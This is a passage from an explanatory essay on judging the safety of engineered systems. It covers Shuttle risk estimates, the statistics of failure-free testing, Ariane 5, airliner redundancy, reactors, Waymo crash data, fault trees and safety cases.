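Designers can include a failure in an estimate only if they have thought of it. *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability* treats a calculated probability of failure as a lower bound because the calculation omits whatever the analysts ignored.

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure this omission. They took the reconstructed risk of the Shuttle and removed what NASA had learned from its two accidents, to estimate what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. The reconstructed risk before the 25th flight was about five times that estimate, so even competent and honest analysts would have been too optimistic. Among older rockets, the total early risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, about three times for the American Atlas, and roughly equal for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an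 earlier rocket.

The sociologist John Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, argues that some such failures are unavoidable. He calls them "epistemic accidents", meaning accidents caused by reasonable but wrong beliefs. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage over Hawaii. Its designers had misunderstood how aluminium weakens under a particular combination of manufacturing flaws, rivet pattern and salty air. Their safety tests did not reveal the mistake because none included that combination.

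A sincere designer can't fix this by thinking harder, but she can allow for it. Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for unknown risks, ranging from about the size of the known risk, for a familiar design built without much time pressure, to nine times that size, for a novel one built in extreme haste. For a new kind of machine built under significant pressure, they suggest about four times. If its designers calculate a risk of 1 in 1,000, they should claim no better than 5 in 1,000, or 1 in 200. These figures are rough, since most of the data come from space flight and some of the margins are based on a single family of rockets. The designer also can't use the margin to work out which part to fix, so she still needs people with different experience to look at her work.

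### The inside view

People take what psychologists call the inside view when they forecast from the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. A designer who has fixed every fault she found will naturally feel that few remain, even if earlier machines failed after their designers had done the same.

The Shuttle's risk could be estimated from the record of earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the safety officer of the launch range, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 probably could not be achieved. Each Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets, which doubled the risk.

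NASA officials replied that Ullian's figures came from unmanned rockets, whereas for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. They had some reason to expect a manned vehicle to do better, because its builders took more care. But they needed evidence of how much the extra care had achieved, and without it their figure rested only on design intent.

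This is the cause that a designer can best correct alone. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that forecasters choose a class of comparable cases, find out how those cases turned out, and move their estimate towards that record. For ranges, the 2025 blog post suggests an even simpler method: writing down a range that feels right, then making it about one and a half times as wide. The post tried this on only one question, about an American footballer's career, and the original range would have been wide enough. In comments at the end of the post, Jon Baron doubted that any mathematical correction would work consistently. Still, a crude correction seems better than none when most errors go in the same direction.

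### Money and deadlines

A designer may also make a sound estimate and then come under pressure to improve it. Feynman showed how this could happen without anyone lying. NASA had originally planned to approve an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. Engineers then found cracks in some turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit for the blades at that same time.

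When people objected that the 1,375-second limit no longer included a safety factor of two, its defenders replied that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Half of that was 1,900 seconds, so they considered the limit cautious. But two other sets of blades that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Some people also argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

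NASA officials reasoned similarly about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam has cracked a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers hadn't meant the beam to crack at all. Downer is more forgiving, because he thinks engineers could not have known beforehand which of the machine's many small differences from their predictions mattered. That may excuse their failure to foresee the accident, but it doesn't justify claiming that the risk was 1 in 100,000.

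Feynman blamed the weakening of the rules on a launch schedule that the engineering could not keep up with. He suggested that NASA either gave its official risk figure to secure funding or sincerely believed it because managers weren't communicating with their engineers. Harry Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, traces the problem to an Apollo-era administrator who avoided realistic risk analysis because he feared the public's reaction. NASA's former head of reliability says "Statistics don't count for anything" in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

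A designer can do least about this cause on her own. She can refuse to change her estimate, but she usually doesn't set the launch date or decide which estimate the public sees. She may not notice the pressure, because it takes the form of a series of plausible arguments, each for a small concession. The same pressure can affect outside checkers if the company pays them.

### When to listen to insiders

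The people who used designers' figures were often even worse judges of a technology's safety than the designers. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, described a "certainty trough". The people who produce technical knowledge are often quite uncertain about it, because they have seen the awkward results and know which assumptions they made. Managers and users who are committed to the technology see only the finished figures and are more certain. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders who distrust the technology and the people behind it. MacKenzie's curve is a sketch not based on measurements, but NASA's engineers and managers fit it well.

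The engineers who knew the Shuttle's main engines best were more confident in them than NASA's own engineers were. Feynman reported that NASA's engineers at the Marshall center put the chance of an engine causing a mission to fail at 1 in 300, while the managers above them claimed 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000. Their commercial interest may explain the lower estimate, but they may also have been right, since no engine failure ever destroyed a Shuttle. The flight record can't show whether they were, because even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of such a loss, the chance of 135 flights without one would have been about 26 per cent.

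The trough is therefore a reason to ask the engineers as well as their managers, but not to believe whatever the engineers say. Their doubts usually deserve more weight than their assurances. An engineer who says that a seal is eroding may delay the launch and annoy her boss, so she is unlikely to say it without a reason. She might say that the seal is fine even without a good reason, because that pleases everyone.

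In the earlier invented market, 700 of 1,000 new devices are safe. If engineers object to 60 per cent of the unsafe devices and 10 per cent of the safe ones, an objection lowers the probability that a device is safe from 70 to 28 per cent, while the absence of one raises it only to 84 per cent. If managers punish objectors, so that engineers speak up about only 12 per cent of the unsafe devices and 2 per cent of the safe ones, an objection still lowers the probability to 28 per cent, but silence raises it only to about 72 per cent.

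This reasoning fails if the engineer objects to every product, or if she gains from the delay because she works on a rival design. It is strongest when her doubt is specific enough for someone else to investigate, as the doubt about O-ring erosion was. An assurance can deserve as much weight as a doubt if it comes from someone who has a good record of predicting how similar machines perform and who was free to say the opposite. A hospital that hears no objections from a pump's engineers should find out what happened to the last engineer who raised one, to help judge whether the others were free to object.

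## Testing and operating record: what a run without failures shows

A hospital that doubts the designers' forecasts can ask for a test of the pump. If the pump gives 10,000 doses without a mistake, that run's value as evidence of safety depends on how the testers chose the doses and how rare a failure the hospital wants to rule out.

### Two reasons to test

Engineers who test to find faults pick the cases most likely to go wrong. When they test to estimate risk, they draw cases at random from the technology's operational profile, which describes the conditions it meets in real use and how often it meets each one.

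Suppose that one button press in 5,000 triggers the invented pump's midnight fault, because it comes just after midnight and within ten minutes of the last dose. A tester who suspects the clock can find the fault in one try, but if she pressed at random she would need about 3,500 presses for an even chance of finding it. A long random test would also let her estimate roughly how often patients would get a wrong dose, which the targeted test cannot do. If testers try 10,000 cases chosen to expose faults and the pump passes them all, the hospital has reason to be encouraged, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from that result.

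Software needs more testing than a beam does. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, so engineers can overload it once and trust it with normal loads. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that software lacks this continuity. A program can handle one input correctly and fail on a nearly identical one, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from excessive stress.

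Software can have a probability of failure even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that a program either matches its specification or doesn't. But its inputs are unpredictable, so its failures occur as if at random.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a pump fails with probability *p* on each dose and that the doses are independent. The chance that *n* doses all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, testers can ask how large *p* could be before such a run would be hard to believe. By convention, they draw the line at a chance of 5 per cent:

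(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in *n* trials can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is no higher than about 3/*n*. For the pump's 10,000 doses without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a hospital that gives 100,000 doses a year could expect as many as 30 failed doses a year. If one of the 10,000 doses had failed, the bound would have been about 4.7 in 10,000. If the engineers then changed the software to fix the fault, they would strictly have to restart the count from zero.

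By the same rule, a claimed failure rate of one in *N* needs about 3*N* trials without a failure to support it. The best-known target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini don't find this excessive, because a system that only just met the target would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But demonstrating it by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one unit or 342 years on a thousand units running side by side.

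### Can testers go faster?

Butler and Finelli examined several ways to shorten the wait. For a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated that testers running one unit would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 units, they would wait about 114 years.

Testers could also run the software faster than it runs in real use, which works for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip.

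Developers can plot how a program improves as they fix faults and predict when it will be good enough, but the predicted wait can be impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. At that rate, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued.

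The faults that cause failures most often appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it brings a smaller improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and they see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

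### An even chance

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what odds a person should give that a system will get through its next period of operation without failing, if she knows only that it has already run for *t*₀ hours without a failure.

Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour. The chance of surviving *t* hours is then e^(−λ*t*). To represent ignorance, they treat every value of λ as equally likely before the test. After *t*₀ clean hours, Bayes' theorem gives each value a probability density of *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀), so high failure rates have become unlikely. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over all these values gives

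*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a one in a thousand chance of running for a million more. Under the same density, λ has a 95 per cent probability of being below 3/*t*₀, which agrees with the rule of three.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is quite so ignorant, and that the builders may have good reasons to expect their system to do well. But confidence in the system then depends almost entirely on those reasons rather than on the test. In one of their examples, a person concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, she must have put the chance at 46 per cent before the test began.

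Suppose she bases this prior confidence on the developers' method, which has produced a good system every time. If she starts out knowing nothing about the method, *n* successes in *n* projects give the next project a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. After ten successes that chance is 11/12, so the new system has about an 8 per cent chance of missing its target. Even this figure assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone has checked that the old systems met such extreme targets, which developers can rarely show.

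In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that the basic message of their earlier work still held, although cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Doubt now centred on the test equipment, especially the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each output is right. Requirements had also become stricter. The design for a new British reactor called for a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years before. By the rule of three, demonstrating the new figure would take 3 billion simulated emergencies without a failure.

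Readers had often credited them with saying that nobody could justify claiming a failure rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They said they had never proposed a fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They also disagreed with engineers who cited their work as a reason to drop numerical targets and rely on good practice. If the evidence supports only limited confidence, they thought, people should know that before they use the system. This seems right, because the people who use the system face the same risk whether or not anyone calculates it.

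### What the arithmetic assumes

Any inference from a clean record to future safety needs at least these premises:

1. The conditions in the record match the operational profile of the future use.
2. The system has not changed.
3. People noticed the failures that occurred.

Guidance software that had flown successfully many times on the European rocket Ariane 4 failed under new conditions on the first flight of Ariane 5, in June 1996. Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its engines started. One step in the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. The number had never exceeded this limit early in Ariane 4's flights, but it did on Ariane 5, which gained horizontal speed much faster. The backup guidance unit ran the same software, so it failed in the same way, within a tenth of a second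 of the main one.

On Ariane 5, the calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The engineers had apparently kept it because they didn't want to disturb software that worked. The software's good record came from Ariane 4's flights, and nobody had tested the guidance units on Ariane 5's trajectory before the launch.

It isn't always clear whether test conditions match those in service. Before a new jet engine goes into service, its maker fires dead birds into it while it runs. Anyone can see whether the engine survives, but the test is evidence about flight only if it resembles flight in the ways that matter. In his chapter on testing in *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2023) calls this the problem of relevance. Somebody has to choose the number of birds, their weight, their speed and where they hit, and that choice relies on a theory about what damages engines. A further test could check the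 theory, but its designers would face similar choices.

In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an airliner, which landed on the Hudson River in New York. The geese weighed more than any bird used in those engines' certification tests. Engineers can respond by testing with heavier birds, but they can't list every way a test might differ from real flight. Downer's argument therefore implies that a pass depends on engineering judgement as well as on what happened in the test. Bird tests are still useful, since an engine that fails one is plainly unfit to fly.

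A system with a very good record can fail after it is changed. According to Littlewood and Strigini, American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The fault was in new software that AT&T had installed weeks earlier. Software makers often change their products, so a buyer should ask how much of a claimed long record belongs to the current version.

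When failures go unnoticed, an operating record makes a technology look safer than it is. AECL told the Yakima hospital that there were apparently no cases like its own, but the Therac-25 had already given radiation overdoses in Marietta and Hamilton. A morphine overdose can be even harder to notice, because very sick patients sometimes stop breathing for other reasons.

### Why jetliners are so reliable

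If testing can't demonstrate one failure in a billion hours, the reliability of airliners is hard to explain. Downer writes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that, judging by the accident record, their critical systems run for more than a billion hours on average between catastrophic failures. He thinks no set of tests and models could have made them this reliable. To make a system fail only once in 10,000 hours, engineers must understand everything likely to happen in 10,000 hours. For each further factor of ten, they must anticipate events ten times as rare, until the main danger is some property of the machine that nobody thought to test.

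His explanation is that the industry learned from its failures. Engineers calculated and tested what they could. When an aircraft crashed or nearly crashed, investigators worked out why, and the makers corrected the design. This took decades and a lot of money, and companies had to accept findings that they were at fault, which organisations naturally resist. They also had to keep their designs stable so that the lessons from one aircraft would apply to the next, which meant delaying or forgoing new materials and technologies that promised a commercial advantage.

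The evidence that airliners are reliable comes from long service across many aircraft. In round numbers, a fleet of 20,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 billion hours in 50 years. No single model could supply that much evidence when new, so confidence in a new model depends on its similarity to older ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Downer adds that regulators can't define exactly what counts as a "light modification", so a great deal depends on the manufacturer's judgement.

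The record also depends on the people who build and maintain the aircraft. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as the plane climbed from Portland, Oregon. Early reports suggested that Boeing or a contractor had left out the bolts. Downer finds this more worrying than a more unusual failure would have been, because it suggests that the company is losing the habits that produced its record. He admits that one incident is a small sample, but if he is right, the old record is weaker evidence about new Boeing aircraft, even those built to the same drawings as older ones.

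### Does the same argument work for reactors?

Downer treats jetliners as an exception among dangerous technologies. He doesn't think anyone can gain confidence in nuclear reactors in the same way, because there are too few of them, their designs vary too much, and it would be unacceptable to learn from a long series of accidents.

Designers of new reactors often aim for at most one serious core accident in 100,000 years of operation, which is roughly one in a billion hours, the same as the target for aircraft. To support a claim that a design meets this target from experience alone, they would need about 300,000 reactor-years without such an accident. The world has about 440 power reactors, so even if all of them shared one design, this would take nearly 700 years. Power reactors of all types have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island,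 one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years. The builders of a new design can argue that it is much safer than those reactors, but they have to rely on engineering analysis, because the operating record can't show it.

But the differences from aviation are matters of degree. France built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute to share lessons from minor incidents. Plant staff also regularly test pumps, valves and emergency generators, so there are good statistics on how often each fails. Reactors can therefore become safer through experience without a series of disasters. But the statistics on single parts don't cover common-cause failures, in which one event defeats several safeguards together. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators of several reactors at once.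 Downer's claim is strongest for these failures, which are rare and matter most.

### How many miles make a safe car?

Self-driving cars are a good test of these ideas because they accumulate experience quickly and people already know how often human drivers crash. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to them. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its self-driving cars were no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

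Waymo's cars had driven almost that far by the end of June 2026, covering 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. This still doesn't settle whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over that distance. A single death in Waymo's record would raise the upper bound on its death rate to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human average. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways and country roads. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

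The evidence is much better for more common outcomes. Waymo's own analysis, as Clubic describes it, found 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for humans. The 95 per cent upper bound on a count of 3 is about 8, still far below 58. The company also reported 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Chance can't plausibly explain such differences, but the comparison with human drivers may not be fair, and that still needs checking.

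Waymo explains the comparison on its safety data page. It takes its own crashes from reports it must file with the federal government, and bases the figures for human drivers on police records from the same areas, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. Peer-reviewed scientific journals have published the methods, but Waymo's employees did much of the work.

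The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Their overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

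This is good support for Waymo's claim, since the institute chose its own method and reached a similar result for injuries. It isn't wholly independent, because the mileage came from Waymo. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the present data collection system isn't good enough for monitoring a large expansion.

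What a safety record shows also depends on the comparison. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car and may be distracted, so the result may owe more to automatic emergency braking than to better driving. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis can reasonably compare them with its current traffic, but someone choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend with a new car needs a comparison with careful drivers in new cars.

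Injury counts may also favour Waymo because many of its cars are empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their recent miles in California without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. But empty seats don't protect pedestrians, and Waymo also reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so this can't be the whole explanation.

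The premises behind Waymo's record are harder to defend when the company expands. Its published comparison covers ordinary streets, not freeways. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, climate campaigner Hatlestad (2026) recounts that Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after they repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. The problem returned after the company tried to fix it, and in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from every freeway in the state as "an imminent hazard to public safety". The good record on city streets had not shown that the cars could handle a hazard that is much more common on freeways.

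The software also changes, so some of the 271 million miles were driven with earlier versions. Because the whole fleet shares its software, a bad update could affect thousands of cars on the same day. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so it doesn't account for such shared failures.

According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes after eleven incidents in October and November. By the company's account, none caused a collision or an injury, so even a safety record that included freeways would have shown no rise in injury crashes. The regulator acted anyway, presumably because a car that drives into a closed lane could hit road workers.

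## Engineering analysis and the safety case

A regulator that steps in before anyone gets hurt has no accidents to count, so it has to work out what could go wrong. Engineers do the same when the failures they fear are too rare to show up in tests. They go through the design on paper, ask how each part could lead to harm, and argue that the safeguards are good enough. Such an argument can cover untested conditions, but only if somebody thought of them.

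### Hazard analysis

Safety analysis usually starts before there is a machine to test. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarises the process for aircraft and similar systems. Engineers first describe the environment, including the weather, other equipment and the people involved, and then what the system should do there. In the hazard analysis, they look for circumstances in which the environment and the system's intended behaviour could together lead to harm. For an autopilot, one hazard is that the aircraft's nose drops without any command. The engineers then write safety requirements that remove each hazard or make it rare enough, and check that the requirements cover every hazard they identified. A remedy can introduce new hazards. For example, if they add a fire extinguisher to the electronics bay, they must consider what happens if it fails. They therefore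 repeat the process until they find no new ones.

For the morphine pump, an analyst might take the function "give an extra dose when the patient presses the button" and ask what would happen if the dose came too early or twice, and who else might press the button. A patient who has had too much morphine falls asleep and stops pressing it, which helps protect her from further doses, but a well-meaning relative may press it for her. No bench test would reveal this hazard, because the pump is working as designed.

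Software can meet its specification and still be unsafe if it relies on a wrong assumption, as an accident at Warsaw airport in 1993 shows. The software of an Airbus A320 allowed reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft after landing, only when the landing gear on both sides was compressed. The designers took this compression as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. In heavy wind and on a wet runway, the aircraft slid for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, and it ran off the end into an embankment. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the software met its specification flawlessly. The missing step was to ask when an aircraft might be on the ground without the landing gear compressed on both sides.

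Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby count hazard analysis among the most difficult and failure-prone steps in the process.

### Fault trees and shared causes

Once engineers have identified a hazard, they can estimate its probability with a fault tree, a diagram like the one AECL drew for the Therac-25. They write the harmful event at the top and, below it, the failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities where any one of several rare failures would be enough, and multiply them where several failures must happen together, provided that the failures are independent.

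Suppose an error in the pump's main program makes it command a dangerous dose. A dose limit in a separate program and a mechanical stop on the plunger are each designed to prevent that dose, and each fails on one in 1,000 such occasions. If they fail independently, both fail on 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. By the rule of three, the maker could support the figure for each safeguard with about 3,000 trials, whereas testing the pair directly would take about 3 million.

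Now suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both. Such a cause strikes on 0.05 × 1/1,000, or one in 20,000 occasions. Adding the cases in which the safeguards fail separately but at the same time, (0.95/1,000)², brings the total to about 1 in 19,600. The pair is now 51 times worse than the first calculation suggested. The shares in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much depends on them:

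| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards fail together | Three safeguards fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 per cent | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

A third safeguard adds little protection if it has the same weakness as the first two. The wide syringe described earlier would defeat both the dose limit and the mechanical stop, without breaking either, if both measured the dose by how far the plunger had moved.

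The chance of both safeguards failing together is within a factor of two of one in a million only if no more than about one failure in 1,000 has a common cause. To establish that by counting, the maker would have to see about 3,000 failures of one safeguard, none of them shared with the other. At one failure per 1,000 occasions, this would take about 3 million trials, the test that the calculation was meant to avoid. The maker's confidence must therefore come from its reasons for thinking that the two safeguards share no weakness.

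### Redundancy as proof

Aircraft certification uses the same multiplication. Engineers call a part redundant if another part can do its work when it fails. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that redundancy makes machines more reliable and also lets engineers claim levels of reliability that they could not demonstrate in a laboratory. He accepts that redundancy is a useful way to build aircraft but objects to treating the resulting numbers as proof.

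In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane had glided down out of the cloud. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, each a backup for the others. Maintenance can also give separate parts the same weakness, as when staff serviced all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 and left the same oil seals out of each.

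Engineers try to keep backups from failing together by making them different. An aircraft may measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. These precautions help, but Downer argues that nobody can measure how different two designs are. Separate teams may also share assumptions about normal conditions. If they all design their engines to withstand 4-pound birds, a 20-pound swan will be a danger to any of them.

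An extra part can even make a system less safe. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8 per cent. Having four makes it almost impossible to lose them all, but raises the chance of disaster to 3.9 per cent because more engines can explode. Boeing made a similar argument, with far smaller probabilities, for giving its 777 two engines.

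Downer thinks the calculations are largely for show, because regulators' confidence in a new airliner rests mainly on its resemblance to older ones. If he is right, the same calculation deserves less trust for a new kind of machine. His view seems too harsh on fault trees as a design tool, since drawing one can reveal a single part on which the whole system depends, even if nobody believes the failure probability calculated from it.

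### When separate programs fail together

Two copies of the same program share every fault, as those in Ariane 5's guidance units did. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed having separate teams write programs from one specification and using the output that most of the programs agree on. If the teams make different mistakes, that output will nearly always be right.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the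 answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. Most did better than their own programmers had predicted, so these designers were generally not overconfident. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 127 that their individual failure rates would imply if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99 per cent confidence level.

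Several programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one, when checking whether three points lay on a line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer of the group shared several faults with others. Some parts of a problem are probably harder than others, and people who have never met will make mistakes on the same ones.

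Separate programs are still useful. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. Comparing two programs would therefore have exposed at least 98 per cent of an average program's failures. If failures had been independent, though, an average pair would have failed together on fewer than one case in a million, so multiplying the programs' failure rates would have underestimated joint failures by a factor of about 36.

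The experiment covered one problem, most of the students had little professional experience, and the longest program ran to about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. N-version programming fell out of general use because of its cost. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. Versions written by one model seem at least as likely to share mistakes as the 27 students' versions.

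### What a careful process shows

Much of an airliner's safety now depends on software, and nobody can measure whether it fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. Aviation regulators therefore judge the software by how it was developed. Under the DO-178C guidelines, the developers of the most critical programs have to show that they wrote down the requirements, traced the code back to them, reviewed it and tested it thoroughly, but they don't have to supply failure statistics.

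One of these tests is called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the pump gives an extra dose only if the patient has pressed the button, ten minutes have passed and the hourly limit has not been reached. The testers must show that each of these three conditions can change the outcome by itself. They can do this with four tests, one with all three conditions met and three with a single condition missing. These tests would catch a condition that the programmer had included but that had no effect, though not the missing daily limit, because the program contains no such condition to test.

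The inference from a careful process to a safe product seems to need these premises:

1. The developers followed the process.
2. Software from that process has rarely failed dangerously.
3. The new software resembles the old in whatever made the process work.

Aviation provides good evidence for the second premise. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that software met its safety requirements. Developers achieved this with fairly elementary methods, mainly code reviews, testing and tools that examine a program without running it. But Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures that did occur to wrong or missing safety requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. The record therefore supports the claim that aviation software does what its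 specification requires, but it is much weaker evidence that the specification is safe.

The inference from a good process to dependable software is weaker outside aviation. In a factory, a sample of bolts is evidence about the process that made them, and so about the bolts that nobody sampled. The National Research Council argued that this reasoning works for large numbers of identical products, whereas software teams rarely build the same thing twice. It concluded that a better process can lead to better software, but that the correlation is too weak to count as evidence of dependability, and that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Aviation also has cautious designs, trained crews and mechanical backups, and nobody has built airliners with carelessly written software for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of its safety record is due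 to the software process.

A careful process helps keep other evidence usable, for example by making sure the maker ships the version it tested. A poor process is therefore a strong reason for doubt, even if the program happens to be good.

### The safety case

Instead of following a fixed procedure, designers can state what must be true of the finished system and argue for it in a document called a safety case. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes the version that the British Ministry of Defence requires: a structured argument, backed by diverse evidence, that a system is safe for a stated purpose in a stated environment. Some AI developers have begun to borrow the idea.

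The National Research Council gives a short example. The goal is that a radiation machine must not harm people, and the maker might support it as follows:

- Claim: the machine's beam never exceeds a stated intensity.
- Argument: a mechanical interlock limits the beam.
- Evidence: extensive tests show that the interlock works.

The layout lets a critic question the step from each line to the next. For instance, the goal is much wider than the claim. A beam of the right intensity can still cause harm if the patient moves or if staff put the wrong patient on the bed. A full safety case would need a separate branch for each of these hazards and would have to state its assumptions about the staff. AECL would have had trouble filling in the second line for the Therac-25.

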